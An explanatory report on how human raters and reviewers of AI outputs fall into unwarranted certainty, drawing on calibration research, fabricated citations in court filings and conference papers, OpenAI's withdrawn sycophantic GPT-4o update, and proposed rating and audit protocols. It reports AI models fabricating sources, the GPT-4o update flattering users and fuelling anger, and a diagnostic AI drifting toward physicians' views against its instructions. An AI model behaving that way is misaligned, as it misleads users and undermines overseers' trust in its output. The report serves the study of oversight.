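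Kahneman had experienced the problem as a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army. After each interview, he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel just as confident about each new candidate.

How well AI rating meets the two conditions depends on the task:

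| What the rater judges | Regular cues to correctness | Prompt feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A short program with a thorough set of tests | Yes, the test results | Yes, within minutes |
| A summary of a document the rater has | Yes, if the rater compares the two | Only if someone audits the verdicts |
| Legal or medical advice | Some | Seldom, and often months later |
| A plan for years of research | Few | Hardly ever |

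Experts who learned to judge their colleagues' work may also take an orderly argument with correct terminology as a sign of knowledge, but these features are weaker evidence of knowledge when a model wrote the text.

Training can weaken the remaining cues. The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' raters contained fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for first, although many were wrong. A rater who had learned from experience to recognize bad code by such mistakes would have had good reason to approve these programs. Unlike the fires a commander studies, a model trained on raters' approval adapts to the people judging it, so experience with an earlier version may make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

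Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for such situations, and also borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and confirmed his predictions. Raters can face a milder version of this problem. An employer without known answers may assess them by how well they agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues partly did when selecting raters. On the questions Koriat found misleading, this would reward raters who confidently made the common mistake.

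Expertise also tends to cover only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and give the example of auditors, who may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A radiologist has practised reading scans, with later diagnoses as feedback, but may never have practised finding errors in an AI-written report. Professionals and the people who rely on their verdicts both have difficulty seeing where the expertise ends.

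Good feedback seems to reduce overconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites studies in which expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters showed little or no overconfidence, and notes that they all regularly learn how their judgments turned out. Some of the medical studies also found better calibration after training with feedback. Aiyer and colleagues warn that without feedback, clinicians may carry on as though they had been told they were right. Most raters of AI outputs are in the same position, because they get no feedback on their verdicts.

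### Overconfidence that comes from the choice of questions

Critics of this research argue that much of the overconfidence comes from how psychologists ran their experiments. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, propose that people judge well when questions fairly represent the world they know. A person who doesn't know which of two cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large cities in the former West Germany had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

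According to the theory, someone who has learned this regularity picks the city with the team as the larger one and states about 91% confidence. On randomly chosen pairs of cities, that person is well calibrated. A researcher who prefers surprising questions will include too many pairs in which the city with the team is smaller, which will make the same person look overconfident. Two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues supported the theory.

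The objection gives good reason to doubt the size of the effects in many experiments. Koriat deliberately looked for misleading questions, and accepts that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions fairly. The two hard cases in the physicians' experiment were surely also unusual. None of these results can show how often a working expert is confidently wrong.

Fair sampling removes overconfidence, but confident errors remain. Even on randomly chosen pairs, the person who relies on the football cue states 91% confidence and is wrong 9% of the time.

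The objection also depends on who chooses the questions. In ordinary use, a rater sees whatever the model produces, and training for approval can make misleading outputs more common even if no researcher picks trick questions. A rater who was well calibrated at first can then become overconfident, as in the example of the hidden installation errors.

### Overconfidence that comes from noise

In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different statistical objection. They reanalysed three studies and showed that researchers can find apparent overconfidence or underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they sort it. They explained this with a model in which people hold reasonable beliefs but make random errors when expressing those beliefs as numbers.

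Suppose a rater gives 800 verdicts and is right on 70% of one half and 90% of the other, so the verdicts deserve 70% and 90% confidence respectively. The rater's stated confidence is 10 points too high a quarter of the time, 10 points too low a quarter of the time, and accurate the rest of the time.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 70% |
| 70% | 200 | 70% |
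| 80% | 200 | 80% |
| 90% | 200 | 90% |
| 100% | 100 | 90% |

A rater whose confidence ratings are noisy but unbiased can seem overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, because extreme ratings are the most likely to contain extreme errors. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates showed a similar pattern, so noise may account for some of their false certainty.

Noise of this kind can't explain all of these results. It doesn't change average confidence, so the rater in the table is 80% confident on average and right 80% of the time. The physicians' average confidence, however, was far above their accuracy on the harder cases. Noise also weakens the relationship between confidence and accuracy without reversing it, whereas Koriat's students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones on the misleading questions.

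The source of the false certainty matters to an overseer mainly because it affects the remedy. Asking the same rater again after a delay and averaging the two numbers should reduce false certainty that comes from noise, but a rater misled by a feature of the output will probably be just as sure the next time. Either way, 10 of the 100 verdicts that the rater in the table called completely certain are wrong.

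### Eyewitnesses who are right when they are sure

Eyewitness research offers the most hopeful comparison. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that a witness who is highly confident in a first identification is usually right, provided the police run the line-up properly. They judged that psychologists had been too pessimistic in long telling courts that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

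A proper line-up contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect, and warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness says how confident they are right after choosing, before anyone comments on the choice. Confidence expressed later, such as at trial, is much less reliable, because other people's reactions may have raised it.

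Some of these rules carry over to AI rating. An overseer can record raters' confidence before they talk to each other, a step that Carro and colleagues' results on group discussion also suggest. Telling raters that an output may well be wrong resembles the warning to the witness. But a line-up must not draw attention to the suspect, whereas an AI answer usually presents one conclusion and argues for it. The witness also saw the culprit, while a rater may have no independent knowledge of the right answer, and good procedure can only protect knowledge a person already has.

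### What happens once a confident error is exposed

Some research suggests that confident errors are not always the most harmful. In *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (2001), Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe had people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the right answers and later retake the test. People were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than those they had made in doubt. A likely reason is that people are surprised, and so pay more attention, when something they felt sure of turns out to be false.

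Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh reported in 2011 that the effect was still present after a week, but that people who had forgotten the correction were especially likely to go back to their confident errors.

Rahman and colleagues' debate judges seem to have done the opposite, correcting confident errors less often than doubtful ones. This is probably because Butterfield and Metcalfe gave people the answer, which they had little reason to dispute, whereas the judges heard two advocates argue for opposite verdicts and could keep believing the one they already agreed with. Confident errors may therefore be easy to correct with an authoritative answer but hard to correct with an argument.

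AI raters seldom receive authoritative answers, especially about verdicts that nobody rechecks. Suppose a rater corrects 80% of confident errors but only 60% of doubtful ones once they are exposed. If a second check exposes 10% of the confident errors and half of the doubtful ones, the rater corrects 8% of all confident errors and 30% of all doubtful ones. The rater would correct a larger share of the confident errors only if the check exposed them more than three-quarters as often as the doubtful ones.

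Hypercorrection also doesn't change the verdicts a rater has already given. If a developer has trained a model on a mistaken label, correcting the rater later won't remove the label's influence. The benefit is in future ratings, because raters may learn the most from confident errors that are exposed. Among professionals, pride could reduce that benefit. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study that linked higher confidence with less willingness to admit mistakes.

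### Professionals who work with machine advice

Clinicians used computer advice long before language models existed, and studies conflict on how it affected their confidence. Aiyer and colleagues describe one study in which clinicians who adopted a system's diagnosis were no more confident afterwards, and another in which the system raised both confidence and accuracy. In two more, clinicians were less confident in the decisions for which they had used the system's recommendations, perhaps because they turned to it when they were already unsure. Separately, Kahneman and Klein warn that people who supervise an algorithm tend to become passive and less vigilant.

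Research on language models suggests that ability may offer less protection against confident error when people work with AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews evidence on self-assessment, including two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. In these experiments, 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

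Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among people who used the language model, the gap in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared. If the same happens in rating, choosing the most skilled raters will still make verdicts more accurate, but may not make them better calibrated. However, participants estimated their total test scores, so the experiments don't show how sure they were of each wrong answer.

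Experienced programmers can misjudge AI assistance too. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This shows that years of practice in a job may not teach people to judge what AI contributes to it. However, the trial measured beliefs about speed, not confidence in verdicts, and used AI tools from early 2025.

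Self-confidence can help raters judge AI outputs. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch discusses, people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people who trusted their own abilities more reported evaluating its output more actively. But in an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An overconfident expert may therefore approve fewer wrong outputs than a modest one but reject more correct ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

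Koch reviewed work up to March 2026 and found that the direct evidence comes mainly from logic problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys. Koch calls for replication in coding, writing, clinical reasoning and workplace decisions. Researchers running a trial with professional raters would need to report the raters' confidence in wrong verdicts separately from their average confidence, as Han and Dunning did.

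## Records from courts, peer review and a withdrawn model update

Experiments can show how often people approve a wrong output, but not what harm follows. Records from practice sometimes show the harm, but they rarely include anyone's confidence. A missed error has at least three possible explanations: the reviewer felt certain, the reviewer didn't look and so may never have formed a view, or someone voiced a doubt that the procedure didn't take into account. Better calibration would help only in the first case.

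### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers and people representing themselves cite them in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The 2026 matters average roughly 400 a quarter, close to the plateau of 350 to 400 that Charlotin described earlier that year in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

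*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, is unusually well documented because the lawyers gave sworn statements. A lawyer named Copeland used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who worked it into a ten-page brief. According to the special master's order (C.D. Cal., 2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that Copeland had used AI and didn't ask.

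The brief went to Michael Wilner, the special master the court had appointed to handle part of the case. Wilner couldn't confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, K&L Gates refiled the brief without those two citations but with the other errors. About nine of the 27 citations had errors, and at least two of the cases did not exist, according to a passage of the order in the AI Incident Database. If nine were wrong, a careful check of five citations chosen at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one error.

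Neglect explains the first filing better than false certainty does, because the lawyers skipped the check. They may have trusted a colleague's work, but the order doesn't record how sure anyone was. By the second filing, however, Wilner had voiced a doubt, and the lawyers dealt only with the two citations he had named.

In a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, Wilner says he too was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the brief's cited authorities before he looked them up and found the error. Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (2025) reports that the two firms had to pay $26,100 in special master's fees and $5,000 in defence costs. Wilner also struck the brief and denied the plaintiffs the access to evidence they had requested.

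Courts sometimes adopt these errors in their rulings. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. Justice Land's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) recounts that the prosecutor opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases, and also wrote most of the trial court's order denying it. The order contained nine citations to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point. According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, the prosecutor admitted using AI and not verifying the citations. The Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that it also sent the case back for a new order, which neither side's lawyers could write. There is no record of whether the trial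 judge believed the citations or didn't look them up.

An opponent doesn't always catch such errors either. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the court found through its own research that the defendant's brief cited nonexistent cases, then asked the plaintiff's lawyer why they had gone unnoticed. Debate between AI models would offer just as little protection if the opponent didn't check the other side's claims.

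Some lawyers' explanations point to false certainty. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could invent information, or had taken it for a curated legal database. Lawyers who believed this would have had little reason to check. But lawyers facing sanctions also have an incentive to plead ignorance, and the excuse has become less believable as the problem has become well known. In one Alabama case described in Scientific American, a lawyer promised not to cite invented cases again, then did it again in the next sentence.

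### Why warnings did not lead people to check

Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases keep appearing despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on the use of AI. Boston University research reported in 2026 suggests some reasons. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning about summaries led students to check them significantly more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some participants said they trusted AI with mathematics, while others said they were short of time. Failure to check can therefore come from either false certainty or time pressure.

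In an earlier trial, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and what its limits are. All the students then solved math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't reduce this.

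Experience may work better than a general warning. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). However, students who check more often will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether finding them led to more checking or the reverse. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people feedback after each item and paid them for right answers. Scientific American reports that both measures reduced reliance on faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

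In research from Lancaster University, people sorted images with guidance that was right only half the time. Those with positive attitudes to AI did worse than others when told that the guidance came from AI, but not when told that it came from people, which suggests misplaced trust. A March 2026 paper found a different problem among service workers, who failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to errors, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. Asking such workers to be less confident would do little unless checking also became part of their job.

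### Invented references in papers that passed peer review

Expert reviewers have missed similar fabrications in research papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). At least three reviewers had reviewed each of those 53 papers. GPTZero sells the software used for the scan, but its staff also checked every flagged citation by hand.

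*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from AI and security venues and confirmed invalid citations in 604. The share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Much of the earlier period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all the invalid citations, and reviewers were already missing them without it.

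In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 NeurIPS citations by type. Two-thirds were completely invented. About a third had a real identifier or link that led to an unrelated paper, which could have falsely reassured a reviewer who clicked on it. But two gave the author as "Firstname Lastname", which hardly anyone who read them could have believed. This is strong evidence that the reviewers didn't read the reference lists closely. Ansari also stresses that every citation combined at least two kinds of deception, but this result means little because the coding method assigned two categories to each citation.

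Reviewers' own accounts also support the explanation that they miss citation errors because they don't check carefully. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't thoroughly check references, and 74.5% of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. People who hold that view are unlikely to treat a paper's acceptance as proof that its references are sound.

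For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203. The interviewees checked only some citations because they lacked time, gave priority to a paper's novelty, or thought checking was the authors' job. They generally trusted citations until something looked wrong, and one wouldn't spend time checking related work that seemed reasonable. Reviewers can therefore miss a plausible error because they see no reason to check it, even if they aren't certain it's correct. Some interviewees also avoided strong criticism in fields they didn't know well, so reviewers may have doubts they never voice.

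The board of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told Goldman (2026) that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Reviewers told to flag invented references won't necessarily search for them. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 guidelines of six conferences and found that only those of ICLR, another leading AI conference, explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without specifying how many.

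GPTZero found invented citations in some 2026 ICLR submissions that reviewers had given an average rating of 8 out of 10. ICLR's organisers then added a separate check. According to ICLR's retrospective (2026), they used software to compare references with bibliographic databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. The organisers rejected papers with confirmed invented citations and let authors appeal.

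The organisers of the 2026 conference of the ACL, an association for research on language technology, ran a final check on papers they had already accepted and rejected more than 100 because they contained nonexistent references. Reviewers had caught many other invented references earlier in the process.

Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to check 2,530 flagged citations. The damage to research is harder to estimate. The NeurIPS board points out that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may have asked a model to format an incomplete reference to a real source. Ansari objects that readers can't verify a claim whose supporting source doesn't exist. Both can be right, since a reviewer may miss an invented reference and still be correct to accept the paper. These counts therefore don't show how many acceptances were mistakes.

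### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes who had checked the model and why the company released it anyway.

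The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

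OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' misgivings and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

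This is the clearest of the three cases in which a procedure failed to address a doubt. The escalation model assumes that a doubtful verdict gets a second check, but here the people in charge heard the doubt and overruled it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, so their doubt was vague and easy to overrule when the numbers looked good.

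Overconfidence may also have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report how confident the decision-makers were. Users' ratings, like those in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, measured satisfaction rather than confidence.

The potential harm was large because a single decision affected so many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though the company doesn't say how many used the faulty version or were harmed. One error, even one that someone doubted, can therefore do more damage than many confident errors in individual ratings.

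OpenAI has since promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy evaluations, and block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is a poor guide to which ones to block. Whether OpenAI should have stopped this release because of their misgivings therefore depends partly on how often they have misgivings about models that turn out to be fine, a figure the company's account doesn't include.

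### How selection shapes these records

All these records contain only errors that somebody caught. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The Canadian National Magazine points out that its country's data omit any fabrication that gets past the judge, the opponent and the parties. The data also omit fabrications that a careful lawyer deletes before filing. Without counts of these missing cases, nobody can calculate how often checks fail, let alone how often confident checks fail.

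Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. The tracker's October 2026 total implies 939 matters from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Government reported 712 at the end of 2025. If both figures come from Charlotin's database, more than 200 older cases were added later. Shmatko and colleagues confirmed invented citations in about 1% of NeurIPS papers, but *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an automated check that found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and a security conference. The two checks used different standards of proof, so the true share for NeurIPS remains uncertain.

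Selection may also make neglect look more common than it is. A nonexistent case is easy to expose once someone searches for it, but an argument that misuses a real case may convince later reviewers as well as the first. Suppose reviewers miss 100 errors because they don't look and 100 more because they look and are convinced. If later readers catch 60 of the unchecked errors but only 10 of the convincing ones, 86% of the recorded errors will be due to neglect, even though false certainty caused just as many errors. Later readers can easily catch errors like the nonexistent cases in *Lacey* and the "Firstname Lastname" references.

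## Rating protocols that flag certainty without a check

Court files and peer reviews seldom show why someone missed an error. An overseer can distinguish false certainty, neglect and an overruled doubt only if raters record their verdict, confidence and checks separately. A protocol that escalates only doubtful verdicts always misses unverified certainty, which is high stated confidence without a completed check of the claims that decide the verdict.

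### What the record contains

A claim decides the verdict if the rater would change the verdict on learning it was false. Most statements in a long answer don't meet this test, so the list of deciding claims can be short. For each one, the rater notes whether they checked it, what source they used, and what they found.

Suppose an AI answer tells a lodger that the landlord owes twice the deposit for returning it late. A rater approves the answer with 95% confidence and fills in this invented record:

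| Claim that decides the verdict | Checked | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law sets a 30-day deadline | Yes | Official text of the statute | Supported |
| The penalty is twice the deposit | Yes | Official text of the statute | Supported |
| The law covers lodgers in the landlord's own home | No | None | Unknown |

Both completed checks support the answer, but the verdict still counts as unchecked because the rater has not confirmed whether the law covers lodgers. If it excludes them, the answer is wrong even if the rest is accurate. A single box labelled "I checked this answer" would have hidden that missing check.

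The record depends on someone noticing which claims matter. A rater who assumes that lodgers and tenants have the same rights won't list the third claim. A specialist or an AI could write the list instead, but they may miss the same claim.

### Four combinations of confidence and checking

With a confidence threshold of 90%, every rating falls into one of four groups:

| | All deciding claims checked | At least one deciding claim unchecked |
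|---|---|---|
| Confidence 90% or more | Accept, but audit a small random sample | Ask the rater to check the missing claim, or put the rating in a pool for random audits |
| Confidence below 90% | Send to someone with different expertise or tools | Ask the rater to finish the check, then sort the rating again |

The original rater can usually finish a check with less effort than a new person would need to start one. If the rater lacks the time or knowledge, someone else can audit the rating instead. The overseer should keep the rater's stated confidence from both before and after the check, to see how much the check changed it.

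A rater who has checked everything and still feels unsure has probably exhausted the sources they know how to use, so a similar person reading the same sources is unlikely to resolve the doubt. The rater should write down what the doubt is about, and someone should have to answer it. This rule might have led OpenAI to investigate its testers' vague misgivings about the GPT-4o update.

Even confident, checked ratings need some audits, because a rater may have misread a source or claimed a check that never happened.

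### When a second check is worth its cost

Let e be the error rate in a group of ratings, L the average loss from an error that nobody catches, c the chance that a second check catches an error, and k the cost of the check. Without a second check, the expected loss per rating is eL. With one, it is k + e(1 − c)L. The check is therefore worthwhile when

e × L × c > k

If a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $100, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds 12.5%. If the budget is too small for every worthwhile check, the overseer should start with the ratings where checking prevents the largest expected loss per dollar.

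The error rate used to estimate the benefit of a check must come from ratings that someone has tested for accuracy, not from raters' stated confidence. In Michael and colleagues' debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were wrong 12% of the time. An overseer who trusted that confidence would have assumed an error rate of 5% or less and underestimated the benefit of a check by more than half. Stated confidence is still useful for sorting ratings into groups.

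The rule assumes that a second check never does harm. Suppose it also overturns a share f of right verdicts, and each of these new errors costs L too. The condition becomes

e × L × c − (1 − e) × L × f > k

When f is 2%, the required error rate rises from 12.5% to 14.6%. False alarms matter most when errors are rare, because then nearly all the verdicts under review are right.

### An example with 1,000 ratings

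The invented table of 1,000 ratings had 900 confident verdicts with 45 errors and 100 doubtful verdicts with 15. Suppose the new record splits them as follows, and a check costs $10, an uncaught error $100, and c is 80%:

| Group | Ratings | Errors | Error rate | Expected benefit of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, checked | 700 | 10 | 1.4% | $1.14 |
| Confident, unchecked | 200 | 35 | 17.5% | $14 |
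| Doubtful, checked | 50 | 5 | 10% | $8 |
| Doubtful, unchecked | 50 | 10 | 20% | $16 |

The overseer can make 100 second checks, and could either use them all on doubtful ratings or split them between the 50 doubtful, unchecked ratings and a random 50 of the 200 confident, unchecked ones.

| Policy | Errors among the ratings checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful ratings only | 15 | 12 | 48 |
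| Split | about 19 | 15 | 45 |

The split catches a quarter more errors for the same money, but three-quarters of the original errors remain under either policy. The budget limits the overseer more than the choice of policy does. With enough money to check all 250 unchecked ratings, the overseer would spend $2,500 to prevent 36 errors worth $3,600, a net gain of $1,100, compared with $200 from checking only the doubtful ratings.

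Without the record, the overseer would see 900 confident ratings with an error rate of 5%. Checking one would cost $10 and have an expected benefit of $4, so escalating only doubtful ratings would be the right policy. The record helps because it separates 200 risky ratings from 700 safe ones. If checked and unchecked ratings had the same error rate, the record would be useless for routing.

The advantage also depends on the second checker, who may be misled by the same fluent answer. If the checker still catches 80% of the errors among doubtful ratings, the split is better only when the checker also catches more than 46% of the confident, unchecked errors.

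Higher stakes also change the result. If each error costs $1,000, even a confident, checked rating is barely worth a second check, with an expected benefit of $11.40. But if second checks overturn 2% of correct verdicts, they are worthwhile only when the error rate is at least 3.7%, so the 700 safe ratings are not worth rechecking.

### Measuring error rates with audits and seeded answers

To apply the rule, the overseer can audit a random sample of confident, unchecked ratings. The share of second checks that find a real error estimates e × c, which the overseer can multiply by L and compare with k. In the example, auditing 50 ratings would find about seven errors, or 14%, but the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Since the break-even share is 10%, the overseer would need to audit more ratings to be sure that second checks are worthwhile.

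Rare errors take even longer to measure. If 100 audits of confident ratings find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. An overseer who never audits confident ratings can't learn how often they are wrong, no matter how many ratings they collect.

Audits can't reveal errors that also mislead the second checker. To detect those, the overseer needs seeded answers, which are outputs of known quality mixed in with the real work. If both raters and second checkers receive them, the overseer can estimate e and c separately.

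*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make programs with known bugs. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the edited program and were asked to make sure the critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

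The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and, on average, more severe than the model's natural errors that raters had already caught. An error rate measured on inserted bugs like these would probably overstate how often raters miss ordinary mistakes. A rate measured on natural errors that raters have already caught would probably understate it, because people can find those errors. A mixture of the two would be safer, with random audits of real ratings as a comparison. The overseer should also limit the number of inserted errors, since raters who meet many of them may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work.

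Seeded answers can also give raters the feedback they usually lack. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In some groups, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. When people learned the right answer after every conversation, this model persuaded them in the fifth conversation 21% of the time. Without feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right.

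Four exposed errors were therefore enough to make people much more cautious. But this model was wrong every time, which is far easier to learn than a pattern of one error in every twenty answers. Raters may need many more seeds to learn when a mostly accurate model tends to fail.

### Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs are meant to prevent unverified certainty rather than find it afterwards. In one, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

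Three designs made people think before they followed the AI. People either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a warning when the AI was uncertain.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Designs that made people think |
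|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that made people think reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but people who had no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. An overseer who mainly wants to catch errors might still choose these designs.

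These results are averages over the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show that deciding first was what helped. The experiment measured people's trust in the AI but not their confidence in their own answers.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, yet the model that was always wrong still persuaded nearly half of those who got no feedback. In the experiments with the clearest contrast, the last conversation was about the question the person had felt least sure of, so they had little reason to defend their answer. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also recorded their own assessment first, then moved on average about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible when both assessments are about equally reliable, but it leaves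 a large error if the AI is badly wrong.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after writing down their own diagnosis. Graders scored each case on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Average scores were 85% for physicians who used the AI from the start and 82% for those who wrote down their own diagnosis first, compared with 75% for the physicians' initial answers without AI. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

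These scores don't separate out the cases where the AI was wrong, when an independent first answer should help most. The AI alone also scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that the AI didn't do this, and that its opinion shifted towards the physicians'. An overseer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the rater's verdict from the AI.

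Recording a first answer does not seem to make people reject good advice on a large scale. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that physicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it, but the AI alone did so 77.1% of the time.

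Recording a rater's own answer before they see the AI's makes the rating record more useful, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A rater who moves from 60% confidence in one answer to 95% in the opposite one without checking anything has probably adopted the AI's conclusion. Such ratings would be good candidates for an audit. The method suits short questions better than long outputs, since raters won't write a whole program before grading one, though they could still write the tests before reading the code.

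### Links from claims to evidence

Checking is quicker if raters can go straight from a claim to its source. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers, and marks relevant points the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages.

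| Average | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
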